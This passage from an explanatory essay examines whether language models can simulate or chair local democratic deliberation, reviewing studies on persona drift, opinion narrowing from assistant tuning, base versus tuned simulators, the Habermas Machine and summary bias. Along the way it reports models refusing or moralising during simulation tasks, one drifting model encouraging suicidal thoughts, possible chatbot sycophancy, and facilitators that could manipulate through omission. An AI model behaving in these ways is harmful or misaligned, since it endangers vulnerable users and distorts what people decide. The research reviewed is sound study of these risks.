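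Lu and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity directly. In one test, Llama played an author who wanted women to be subordinate to men. When the researchers pushed the activity towards the assistant persona, the author instead recommended training programmes and measures against bias, the policies of the people he was supposed to oppose.

In ordinary conversations, the model's position depended mostly on the latest message and much less on its position a turn earlier. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation. Requests for explanations, practical advice or editing kept the model close to the assistant persona, while emotional confessions and requests for a distinctive voice moved it away. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a corrupt financial informant but returned to the assistant's normal range after several requests for explanations.

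This suggests that the questions in a simulated meeting affect which persona the model answers in. "Explain how you weigh the costs and benefits" could return it to the assistant persona, while "What was it like having those men on your bus?" might keep it in the role of the bus driver. This would need testing, since Lu and colleagues studied conversations with a single user rather than debates. But it is consistent with the simulated partisans who changed most in the first round, before a long transcript could have weakened their personas.

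There is also evidence that personas can fade more slowly. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, followed eight fictional characters through more than 100 rounds of conversation with seven models. The characters' responses became more like those of the same model with no persona, especially when users gave them tasks instead of asking the characters about themselves. By the end, the word patterns that distinguished the characters from the default had fallen by 41%. Personas faded less in larger models, but they still faded. At the start, one character answered a harmless question about staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds it refused.

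Debate may make personas less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier research in which instructions that encouraged debate had this effect. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a failure in which the persona remains part of the conversation but the default assistant has taken over as the speaker. A transcript might not reveal this change, because the speech would still appear under the persona's name.

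However, distance from the assistant is not the same as disagreement with it. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far away. A courteous, methodical opponent of immigration could be quite close, so the axis probably measures whether a character keeps his anger and oddities more than whether he keeps his opinion. The three models were also well behind the best of their time, and none reasoned before answering.

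### Fidelity and its price

Some models can play disfavoured characters well. GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 with villains, above the average model's score with egoists, so tuning doesn't impair role-play equally in every model. Political characters can also become more extreme. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), counter-arguments made ideological personas hold their positions more strongly, and the design of the persona mattered more than the choice of model. If the designers of a simulated council guard only against softened views, its members could instead become more entrenched as they argue.

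Developers also have good reasons to accept blander characters. Lu and colleagues found that the further a role took a model from the assistant, the more likely it was to give a harmful answer on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. In a test conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted away from the assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the model's internal activity could move reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in tests with risky roles, with no overall loss of ability. For a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people, some of them in trouble, that reduction seems worth having a less lifelike bus driver in a simulation.

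But those ability tests covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None measured how faithfully the model could play someone it would normally disagree with, so they couldn't detect the loss that matters to the council.

How much safety training interferes with faithful acting may also depend on the situation. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, traced much of the conflict between the two to villainous characters combined with risky requests from users. They trained models to adjust the balance according to how dangerous the combination was, which improved safety without making the characters less useful. A debate about a night shelter needs people with unpopular opinions, but nobody in it has to ask for dangerous instructions. A developer could probably let the bus driver speak more freely there at little risk, although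 whether it should is partly a question of who gets to set the filter.

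## Base models and assistant-tuned models as simulators

If assistant tuning makes a model play some residents badly, the council could use a base model, which has had no such tuning. A base model has learned from text by bus drivers, campaigners and cranks alike, which is a good reason to expect better simulations from it. On some measures base models do simulate people better, but they also have weaknesses that matter a lot in a long discussion.

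### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

Suppose 60% of the people who write about night shelters support them and 40% oppose them. In a base model's training, the penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the writer wrote. If the model gives support a probability of 60%, its average penalty is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. If it gives support a probability of 98%, its penalty falls on supporters' texts but rises much more on opponents' texts, and the average increases to 1.58. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real split.

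Assistant tuning instead rewards the answer that raters prefer. If they prefer the supportive answer even slightly, giving it every time maximizes the reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which leaves some variety. The optimal odds are then the original odds multiplied by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the extra reward for the preferred answer and *β* is the strength of the penalty. The original odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. If *r* is 3.5 times *β*, the new odds are about 50 to 1, a 98/2 split.

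If opinion in the town shifted from a 60/40 split to 98/2, the council's meeting would be much more likely to be unanimous. Six residents drawn at random would all agree 89% of the time, instead of about 5%.

### GPT-3 and "algorithmic fidelity"

Much of the early optimism came from work on GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) argued that GPT-3 contained many biases rather than one, and that a description of a person could bring out the matching bias. The paper defined *algorithmic fidelity* as how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in a model match those in human groups. A model with high fidelity should write text that passes for human, fits the background it was given and lets readers infer that background. Its answers should also show the same patterns as human data, such as which groups vote for whom.

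The researchers wrote a short first-person story from the details of each of thousands of real participants in American surveys. GPT-3 then continued the story, for example by completing "In 2016, I voted for". Its choice matched the person's reported vote 85% of the time for the 2012 election, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. In another test, GPT-3 listed four words describing each party's supporters. Human judges thought that people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the lists that people really had written.

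The voting result is less impressive because the stories included the person's party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, but guessing that they vote for their own party would work about as well. Agreement fell to 74% for weak partisans in 2012 and 2016, and to 53% for independents in 2020, little better than a coin toss. A council needs a simulation most for people like these, whose views it can't guess from a party label.

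Argyle and colleagues called their method *silicon sampling*. Researchers now use it mostly with tuned models, and the results are mixed. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from GPT-5.4 still differed meaningfully from human ones.

### What feedback training changed

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early comparison of base and tuned models. It tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions from Pew opinion polls, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. The score for each comparison is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the model's answers get further from the group's on the answer scale. On a yes-or-no question, a model that puts a probability of 98% on yes scores 0.62 if 60%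 of the public says yes.

GPT-3's largest base version matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well (0.772 and 0.768). A later OpenAI model tuned with human feedback matched both groups less well, especially conservatives (0.661, compared with 0.711 for liberals). Across the poll questions, the base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The tuned models' profile resembles that of the workers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model, many of whom were young and had degrees, according to OpenAI. The researchers warn, though, that they couldn't check who rated answers for the models they tested. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so tuning doesn't always cause the political shift.

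The later OpenAI model also typically gave more than 99% probability to a single answer. For instance, it put approval of Joe Biden above 99%, which few groups of real Democrats would match. Telling models which group to speak for helped a little, but they generally still represented the same groups worst.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) looked for the stage of tuning at which the variety disappears, testing the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and the versions produced by three successive stages of tuning. Each version answered World Values Survey questions as real respondents from 12 countries, using personas of about 60 words. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, so the ideal ratio is 1. If humans split 60/40 on a question and the simulated respondents split 98/2, the ratio would be 0.29.

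The base model scored 1.22, so its simulated people disagreed more than real ones. The score fell to 0.59 after the first stage of training, in which the model learned from examples of good answers, and was still about 0.6 after the later stages, which used preferences and rewards. Rewards therefore can't fully explain the narrowing, because most of it happened before they were used. Learning to answer like an assistant was enough to produce most of the narrowing, and it raised accuracy only slightly, from 50.3% to 51.2%.

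*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in a smaller model. When asked the same question ten times, the base version gave 9.3 distinct answers on average and the tuned version gave 3.6. But the questions were factual, so some of the lost variety may have been wrong answers.

### Stating the split and speaking for it

A larger comparison shows that tuning also has benefits. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas. A model scores 100 if it predicts the spread of answers perfectly and 0 if it does no better than giving every option the same probability. The best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

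Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning helped most where people largely agreed, by up to 40 points, and the benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided (a correlation of −0.94). They measured division by entropy, which for a question with two answers is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share choosing one of them. It is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 at an even split. Tuning stopped helping at about 0.8, which corresponds to a split of roughly 76/24. A town that divides 60/40 over a shelter has an entropy of 0.97, so this is the kind of question on which tuning tends to make predictions worse.

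On average, tuning still improved scores. The researchers estimate that it added 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and that the narrower answers took away 1.7. However, they asked the tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another, while they calculated the base models' answers from the probabilities of the next word. A model that states a group's percentages accurately may still be unable to argue like anyone in the group.

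*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately, using 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. In the first task, each model answered many times in its own words as an individual respondent, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. In the second, the model estimated the percentage of respondents in each category. The table shows the share of answers that would have to change to match the real ones.

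| Model | Speaking as respondents: base | Speaking as respondents: tuned | Estimating percentages: base | Estimating percentages: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

All three base models were clearly better at speaking as respondents, and two of the three tuned models were better at estimating. But the base models' respondents had hardly less error than an even split across the four options, which would have produced an error of 0.271. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, they beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons.

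The base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model produces an assistant's impression of a Republican, whereas a base model draws more directly on what Republicans have written. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that tuning just reduces variety.

The council's simulated meeting therefore depends on the ability that tuning seems to damage. If the council only wants to know how many residents would support the shelter, it could skip the meeting and ask a strong tuned model for an estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, which took part only in the estimating task, had an error of 0.142, the lowest in the study.

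### Refusing, moralising and running on

These studies mostly score the answers. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, also recorded how models failed at the task. They gave six base models and their tuned versions statements to complete. In some, a Republican who likes, dislikes or feels neutral about Democrats is about to give an opinion of them. Others covered race, religion, gender, sexuality and favourite colours.

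Given the same text, the base models added moral commentary about 1% of the time and the tuned models about 40%. Two-thirds of the tuned models' replies included remarks from an AI assistant's point of view. Telling them not to do this reduced the share to almost a quarter, but refusals became more common. Even with the instruction, the tuned models' opinions matched the attitude in the statement about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the base models. A third of the statements expressed dislike, but only 9% of the tuned models' replies were negative.

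The advantage shrank or disappeared on other subjects. The tuned models were slightly more consistent than the base models when simulating people's opinions of cargo shorts. Lyman and colleagues also repeated the four-word test from the GPT-3 study, and almost no model refused. Five of the six base models listed their four words and then kept writing. One of these usually generated an extra instruction to describe the other party and followed it. The sixth base model nearly always stopped after a single word. Most of the tuned models gave four words and stopped.

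The tuned models' words were closer to people's than the base models' were in some ways, such as how often they mentioned social groups, but further away in others. People and base models both used more negative words for Republicans than for Democrats. Tuning greatly reduced this difference, which misrepresents what the public thinks, though it may be more polite in a chatbot. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better and that researchers should test both on their own task.

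### Do base models fail in the same way?

Wali and Tayyab used only tuned models when they reran America in One Room. They suggested that base models fail in similar ways, but neither of the two studies they cited quite supports this.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments on how party loyalty and the wish to be accurate affect people's political opinions. None of the models they tested reproduced the human pattern well. They used "base" to mean a model without a persona, and their models included ordinary chatbots such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, so their result is about the default behaviour of tuned models.

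Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) tested base models in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. They measured how differently Democrats and Republicans rate each party on traits such as honesty and intelligence. Among real people, the gap was about 1.6. It was about 0.1 or less when the base model Mistral Small received only a list of demographic facts, and just over 1 when it received a life story in the form of a long interview. Across their tests, such stories brought the answers up to 87% closer to the human ones, so the models' failure to match people depended heavily on the persona they were given.

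GPT-4o, a tuned model, received the same kind of stories along with notes by simulated experts. Its gaps were closer to the real ones, at about 1.3 and 1.5, but its simulated members of each party agreed with one another too much. The typical spread of opinion within a party, calculated by dividing each gap by the effect size that Kang and colleagues report, is about 0.7 for people, under 0.4 for GPT-4o and 0.8 to 1.0 for Mistral Small. Ziaei also found too much disagreement in the base model and too little in the tuned ones.

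Long stories may help base models more than tuned ones. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that in seven chat models, a one-sentence description of a person's job produced most of the available gain in variety of opinion, and adding demographic details sometimes reduced variety. But the study measured how varied the opinions were, not whether they matched real people's.

### What a base model leaves unsolved

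A base model learns from people who write online, and they are not representative of any town. Argyle and colleagues proposed correcting for this with census data. The model's overall prediction for a vote *V* is the sum of P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*) over all backgrounds *B*, and an organiser can replace the model's P(*B*), the share of people with each background, with the census share. For example, pensioners would get 25% of the seats in a simulated deliberation if they make up that share of the town.

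But the model still supplies P(*V* | *B*), which is what each simulated pensioner thinks. If few pensioners write online, the model has to learn their views from an unusual minority of them, or from younger people writing about them, and giving pensioners extra seats will amplify any resulting mistakes. Santurkar and colleagues found that every model they tested, base or tuned, was poor at representing people over 65, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

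Long discussions are also hard for a model that has not been trained to follow instructions. To create the life stories, Kang and colleagues had base models answer up to ten consecutive interview questions. The models gave inconsistent accounts of where the person had lived, wrote the next question themselves, or switched to computer code. The researchers had a tuned model reject such answers, which reduced the final error by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones. In a simulated meeting, a base model might write the bus driver's speech, continue with the charity worker's reply and then produce the local newspaper's report of the vote. A similar filter could catch this, but it would give a tuned model some influence over what the residents said. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that conversations of several turns have yet to be tested.

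The council would also have trouble getting a good base model, since companies don't release the base versions of their most capable models. In the *SimBench* results, larger models were generally better simulators, both before and after tuning. The council would therefore have to choose between a weaker model without the assistant's habits and a stronger one with them. Nobody outside the companies can check whether base models keep their advantage among the most capable models.

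### Training on people's answers

A third option is to train a model further on what real people said. Leike proposes training models to imitate recorded deliberations, but most of the evidence on this approach comes from surveys and experiments. SOCRATES, for example, improved on its base model by training on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments.

In Ziaei's study, training a tuned model on 100,000 answers from the World Values Survey raised its accuracy on new questions from 49.7% to 57.9%, the best in the study, but the spread of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 of the human level. A likely reason is that accuracy favours the majority answer. In a town where 60% of residents support a proposal, always predicting support is right 60% of the time. Predicting support for a random 60% of residents represents the town much better but is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

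The training reduced the average distance between the model's overall distribution of answers and the human one from 0.69 to 0.55, but the base model, with no survey training, was closer still at 0.52. Ziaei also tried rewarding a smaller model for matching the distribution of answers, and its spread collapsed to 0.21.

Training on human data doesn't always narrow a model's answers. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, and found that it kept the base model's ability to represent divided opinion. But its overall score was only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary assistant version of Llama, which did better where people agreed. Hu and colleagues suggest that a good simulator will need to combine the two kinds of training.

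Each kind of training changes who influences the simulation. With a base model, the influence comes mostly from people who write online and the developers who selected their text. Assistant tuning adds the preferences of raters and of whoever wrote their instructions. Survey training adds the influence of the respondents and of the researchers who chose the questions, but the earlier influences remain. Ziaei's training data included Nigerians' answers, yet the simulated Nigerians showed only 11% of the real spread of opinion, compared with 70% to 87% for people in rich Western countries. The gap between rich Western countries and the others appeared during assistant tuning, and the survey training widened it.

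Survey answers also record which option people chose, but rarely why. If the council trained a model on a survey of its own residents, the simulated bus driver might vote more like a real one, but most of his arguments would still come from the model's earlier training.

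## When people deliberate and the model only facilitates

A model trained on survey answers may predict the bus driver's vote and still have to invent his reasons. The council could avoid this by drawing a few dozen residents by lot and letting them speak for themselves. It would use a language model only to inform them, chair the discussion and write up what they agreed. But a model that controls the agenda and the minutes could still influence the meeting, as a human chair can, without speaking for anyone in it.

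### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to find common ground among people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published their experiments with it in *Science* in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* is the team's later account of what the machine does and doesn't do.

A group of up to five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons. One language model, the generator, reads the paragraphs and drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model, the predictor, estimates from each person's paragraph how much that person would agree with each draft. The program turns these estimates into a ranking of the drafts for each member, counts the rankings as in an election, and passes on the drafts that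 do best.

The participants then rank the drafts they receive and write critiques of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements and runs its simulated election again. The participants rank the revised statements and then choose between the best original and the best revision. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

Suppose five residents discuss the night shelter and the generator drafts three statements. Statement A supports the shelter as planned, B supports it with a curfew and a review after a year, and C prefers the old depot by the ring road. The predictor expects these rankings:

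| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | A | B | C |
| Charity worker | A | B | C |
| Parent | B | C | A |
| Shopkeeper | C | B | A |
| Bus driver | C | B | A |

The machine can count votes by the Schulze method, which picks the option that beats each of the others head to head, if there is one. Here B beats both A and C by 3 to 2, so B wins. Suppose the predictor wrongly predicts that the parent is as keen on the shelter as the nurse is. A then beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so this one error about one person changes the winner from B to A.

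The residents' own rankings can correct this mistake if B is still among the drafts they receive. But residents can't rank a draft that the machine has discarded or never wrote, which could include one that offers the depot as common ground.

### What the 2024 experiments found

About 5,700 people in the UK took part, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while people playing the role of mediator took several minutes. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than the human mediators' and saw them as more impartial. This success came mainly from using a simulated election to choose drafts that people would accept.

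That skill is useful, but it could reward vagueness. All five residents might support "We should treat homeless people with dignity while listening to residents," and the council would learn nothing from it. The team found the statements informative in small groups but worries that much larger groups would get short, bland ones.

The team also used software that compares the meanings of texts to estimate how much the majority and the minority in each group influenced the statement. At first, each side's influence was roughly in proportion to its numbers. After the critiques, the minority had more influence than its share, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. Jarrett's team suspected that the machine tends to disregard outlying critiques, which seems to conflict with this result. Both could be true, since the statement may shift toward the views of two people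 who oppose the shelter and still leave out the depot, an unusual suggestion that only one of them made.

The groups ended up less divided than they started. In a further test on a representative UK sample, separate groups also moved in the same direction on certain topics. This could happen because better arguments tend to persuade people, or because the machine's statements are always biased in the same direction. The team checked for this and found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' opinions.

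The result is more reassuring about persuasion than about the statements themselves, because a statement can misrepresent a group without changing anyone's mind, and the statement is what the council would read. Neither this check nor the analysis of minority influence compared statements from different models given the same opinions, which would have shown how much the wording depended on the model used.

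The team also did nothing to make the drafts cover the range of opinion in the group, apart from removing exact duplicates, and did not address whether participants' claims were true. It says the machine still needs testing on particular parts of the population. The 2,110 people whose data trained it included too few over-65s, and language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If the predictor gets the retired bus driver's preferences wrong more often than the nurse's, the simulated election is unfair to him even though it counts every ranking correctly.

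The Habermas Machine also differs from an ordinary chatbot in how it was trained. The team started with a base model and trained both the generator and the predictor on feedback from people taking part in these deliberations. The predictor was small and dated, but it predicted people's preferences better than a large, modern model that had no such training. A council could build a similar machine from an ordinary assistant, but the machine would also have the assistant's habits, and the 2024 results might not apply to it.

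### Whose opinions a summary leaves out

A summary of 1,000 comments from an online consultation is harder to check than the minutes of a small meeting. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank to test such summaries. It contains the written opinions of 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, refugees and tipping. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and judged how well a summary represented their own view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

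The researchers found that language models were poor substitutes for these judges, with correlations no higher than 0.4. They therefore trained a small model on the human judgments. It reached a correlation of about 0.48, and they used it to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers looked for minority opinions in two ways. For each of two questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. For all ten questions, they used software to pick out opinions that were unlike the others on the same side or theme. The average gap in representation was 0.036, about 34 times the gap between groups chosen at random, and it was similar in all 18 models.

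The gap is small for any one person. The 0-to-1 scale covers eight points of the original ratings, so 0.036 is about 0.3 points on the five-point scale people used. But the gap goes in the same direction in every model, so the council couldn't avoid it by switching models.

It's harder to say how much of the gap is unfair. One of the unusual opinions came from somebody who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of how AI has changed American life could probably leave that out. The bus driver's depot is similarly unusual, but it could solve the council's problem. A fair summary should also give less space to rare opinions than to common ones. The study compared models with one another rather than with human note-takers, who might leave out even more. The scoring model may also be worse at recognising unusual opinions than common ones when a summary does include them.

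The researchers found less than 10% overlap between the two kinds of minority. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something ordinary, often with a lot of hesitation. People with unusual reasons often didn't realise their reasons were unusual. So the council can't find everyone at risk by asking residents whether they feel outnumbered.

The order in which a model reads the comments seems to matter less. When the researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, a comment's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. Yet the study's introduction lists order bias among the findings, another version of its abstract names it as a risk, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats the claim. The researchers didn't test the other 16 models for order effects, and their measure wouldn't detect a summary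 that covers everybody but opens with whoever came first. Still, this is much weaker evidence of an order effect than Sachdeva and van Nuenen found when models debated each other in turn.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

A facilitator may also explain the issue. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests that participants could talk to an AI individually before they meet, to learn about the proposals and work out how to express their own views. It warns that these conversations carry a risk of manipulation. A model could probably influence real residents most directly at this stage, because it would talk to each of them in private.

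Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, measured how such conversations affect people's views on policy. They used 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, such as GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the policies with the model for about ten minutes on average. The control group talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

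Individual answers to the political questions changed by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10, and answers about chatbots by 1.30. Some of that change is people answering differently the second time. Hewitt and colleagues focused on the average change for each proposal, which they compared with the change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support when citizens deliberated also tended to gain support when people talked to a chatbot. The link was statistically significant for both sets of questions and also appeared among people of the same party. The travel conversations produced no such link.

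This counts against a simple account of harmful influence, in which a model pushes everyone towards the opinions its developer trained into it. There is no obvious reason why such pressure would have the same effect as having a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question rival experts and argue with one another. The match makes more sense if the models were giving people some of the same facts and considerations.

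But a model can be biased even when the correlation is high. Suppose that support for three proposals changes by +1, 0 and −1 points in a deliberative poll, and by +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5 after conversations with a model. The correlation is perfect, yet the change for every proposal is half a point more favorable with the model than with deliberation. A model could also match a poll without responding to the evidence. If citizens become more supportive of wind farms after hearing the evidence, a model that always praises wind farms will appear to be a good influence.

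The six models affected opinions in much the same way, with no reliable differences between them. Hewitt and colleagues think this may ease fears that any one model has an unusual effect on people's politics. The similarity doesn't rule out a bias that all six share, and a comparison with deliberative polls will detect such a bias only where it moves opinions away from the polls' results.

The conversations also didn't bring opinions closer together. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, though the rise wasn't clearly larger than in the control group. One explanation the researchers offer, but didn't test, is that chatbots are more sycophantic than a neighbour who disagrees.

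The choice of topics also limits the result. Hewitt and colleagues left out proposals on which the facts had changed since the poll, including those on immigration, and half of their twelve topics were about chatbots. Many people probably have weaker opinions about how a chatbot should cite its sources than about who should live on their street. The experiment also involved one person and one model at a time, so it is evidence about a model that informs people before a meeting but provides little evidence about one that runs the meeting.

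### The same evidence under a different chair

A chair can influence a decision without adding any information. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this in a simulated hospital department where language models played all seven members. The department discussed 20 published cases of patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck. Five specialists reported on each case. Every run reused their reports word for word and changed only the instructions to the chair, who made the final decision, and to the chair's deputy.

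The chair had either no persona or one of three. The consultative chair invites opinions, the autocratic chair values quick decisions, and the avoidant chair fears blame. Each persona had two versions, one with explicit rules of conduct and one that described only the chair's character. The table shows how often the chair decided to operate immediately.

| Chair's persona | Rules of conduct | Character only |
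|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 57% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 77.5% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% |

The figures in the middle column partly reflect compliance with the rules, which required the autocratic chair to decide quickly and dismiss objections. The character descriptions didn't mention surgery, tests or families, yet they still produced more than half of the autocratic effect and about three-quarters of the avoidant one.

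In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and fluid on the brain was one possible cause. The chair with no persona reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose surgery all three times and never mentioned the fluid. In real life, surgeons operated on his neck, but his walking kept getting worse, and a year later they had to treat the fluid too.

Repeating the meeting wouldn't have exposed the problem. The avoidant chair gave the same decision in all three runs of a case 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the chair with no persona. But the avoidant chair asked for more tests in 95% of all runs. If each run had simply had a 95% chance of that decision, regardless of the case, all three would still have agreed about 86% of the time (0.95³). An official who ran the shelter meeting three times and got the same answer might think the result was reliable,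 when the chair had only leaned consistently one way.

The personas mainly affected timing. Even the avoidant chair intended surgery eventually in 88% of runs. But for people sleeping outside in January, a chair's decision to wait for one more traffic survey matters more than what the chair eventually decides.

The study shows that a chair's manner can sway a decision, but it doesn't show that any model has such a manner by default. Bai and colleagues wrote the biases into the chair's instructions and changed the deputy's instructions too, so the effects can only be attributed to the two together. The chair also decided alone, and its simulated colleagues couldn't overrule it, whereas real residents could.

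Assistant tuning gives a model its own character, usually a helpful and considerate one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* warns that a good facilitator's duties may conflict with what users tend to reward, such as agreement and avoiding conflict. A polite model might therefore steer the neighbours away from a quarrel they needed to have. Bai and colleagues' design could test this by replaying the same speeches to chairs based on different models. They did swap the model behind the chair and deputy in a check on ten cases, and the rate of immediate surgery changed by 3 to 20 points, less than it did with the autocratic and avoidant personas.

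### What residents can notice and reject

When real people deliberate, the model loses its largest source of influence because it no longer writes the opinions or casts the votes. It can still shape everything that happens between people giving their opinions and voting.

| Step | Fully simulated meeting | Real residents, model as facilitator | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and arguments | The model writes them | Residents supply them | Speak for themselves |
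| Information | The model may write it | The model may write or explain it | Object, if they know the subject or can ask experts |
| Questions and timing | The model may decide | The model may decide | Challenge a loaded question, but easily miss one that nobody asks |
| Draft statements | The model writes and selects them | The model writes and selects them | Reject the drafts they see, but not choose the others |
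| Summary | The model writes it | The model writes it | Check their own view more easily than other people's |
| Final vote | The model casts it | Residents cast it | Vote against the draft |

In a simulated meeting, nobody objects to a slanted summary, because the model that wrote it also wrote the participants. In a real meeting, a bus driver can point out that he never called for better lighting, but this corrects the summary only if he sees it before the council does and somebody is willing to change it.

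The bus driver also needs the others to have heard him. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never talked to one another, and knew about the rest of the group only through the machine's statements. People may be franker when nobody can connect them with an opinion. But if the machine leaves out the bus driver's idea about the depot, only he knows it is missing, and he may conclude that nobody else liked it. The shopkeeper, who would have liked it, never hears of it. In an open meeting, they could quickly find out that they agree.

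Asking participants whether they were happy with the process won't reveal much of this. People in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never felt unwanted pressure, and usually felt that they had influenced the outcome. Participants would report a facilitator who bullied them, but they can't report an omission they don't know about. How a conversation feels also seems to be a poor guide to how much it influences people. In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, participants found GPT-5 less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet it changed their opinions about as much.

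Some remedies take little effort. The Habermas Machine team suggests showing participants their predicted votes so that they can correct them, and having the machine prompt participants with questions when its predictions are uncertain. A human facilitator could edit the drafts before anyone sees them. The council could also publish the original opinions without names next to the summary, and let any resident add a statement to the ballot. The bus driver could then add the depot himself, so it would matter much less whether the generator had included it.

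These remedies get harder to use as the group grows. For 1,000 residents, the team proposes 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in groups of ten, and then combine those ten results into one. Residents could read the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions. But suppose 50 residents suggest the depot, each at a different table. If every table's statement leaves out a suggestion that only one of its ten members made, the next level never receives an idea that 5% of the residents had independently. Each table would need a way to pass on the suggestions its statement omits, in the words of the people who made them.

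## How to measure the model's imprint

Suppose the council's simulated meeting ends with 62% support for the night shelter, and a resident asks how much of that figure came from the model. The council could rerun the simulation with another model, compare the result with one from real people, or deliberately change the model's bias and see whether the result changes. Each test can detect something the others miss, but only the comparison with real people can show whether 62% is too high.

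### Swapping the model

A swap changes the model and keeps the personas, the briefing and the voting rule the same. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran this test on a simulated social network. They gave 20 to 40 accounts personas copied from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rotated five models among them, so that each persona ran on different models in different runs. A persona's posts drew an average of 11.5 comments each when gpt-oss-20b wrote them and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did. In networks that mixed four models, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 5.6%.

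Comments on a social network aren't votes, but the result suggests that giving each resident a different model may not cancel out the models' biases. The bus driver might get less attention just because the model that writes his speeches has a less engaging style.

The size of the effect also depended on which models took part. In networks of two models, the model explained 10.2% of the variation. That share fell to 2.3% when the researchers left out runs with GLM-4, and rose to 25.2% when they instead left out runs with Magistral.

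### The error that swapping can't find

Let *m* be one model's result, *M* the average result of all the models tested, and *h* the result from real people. Then

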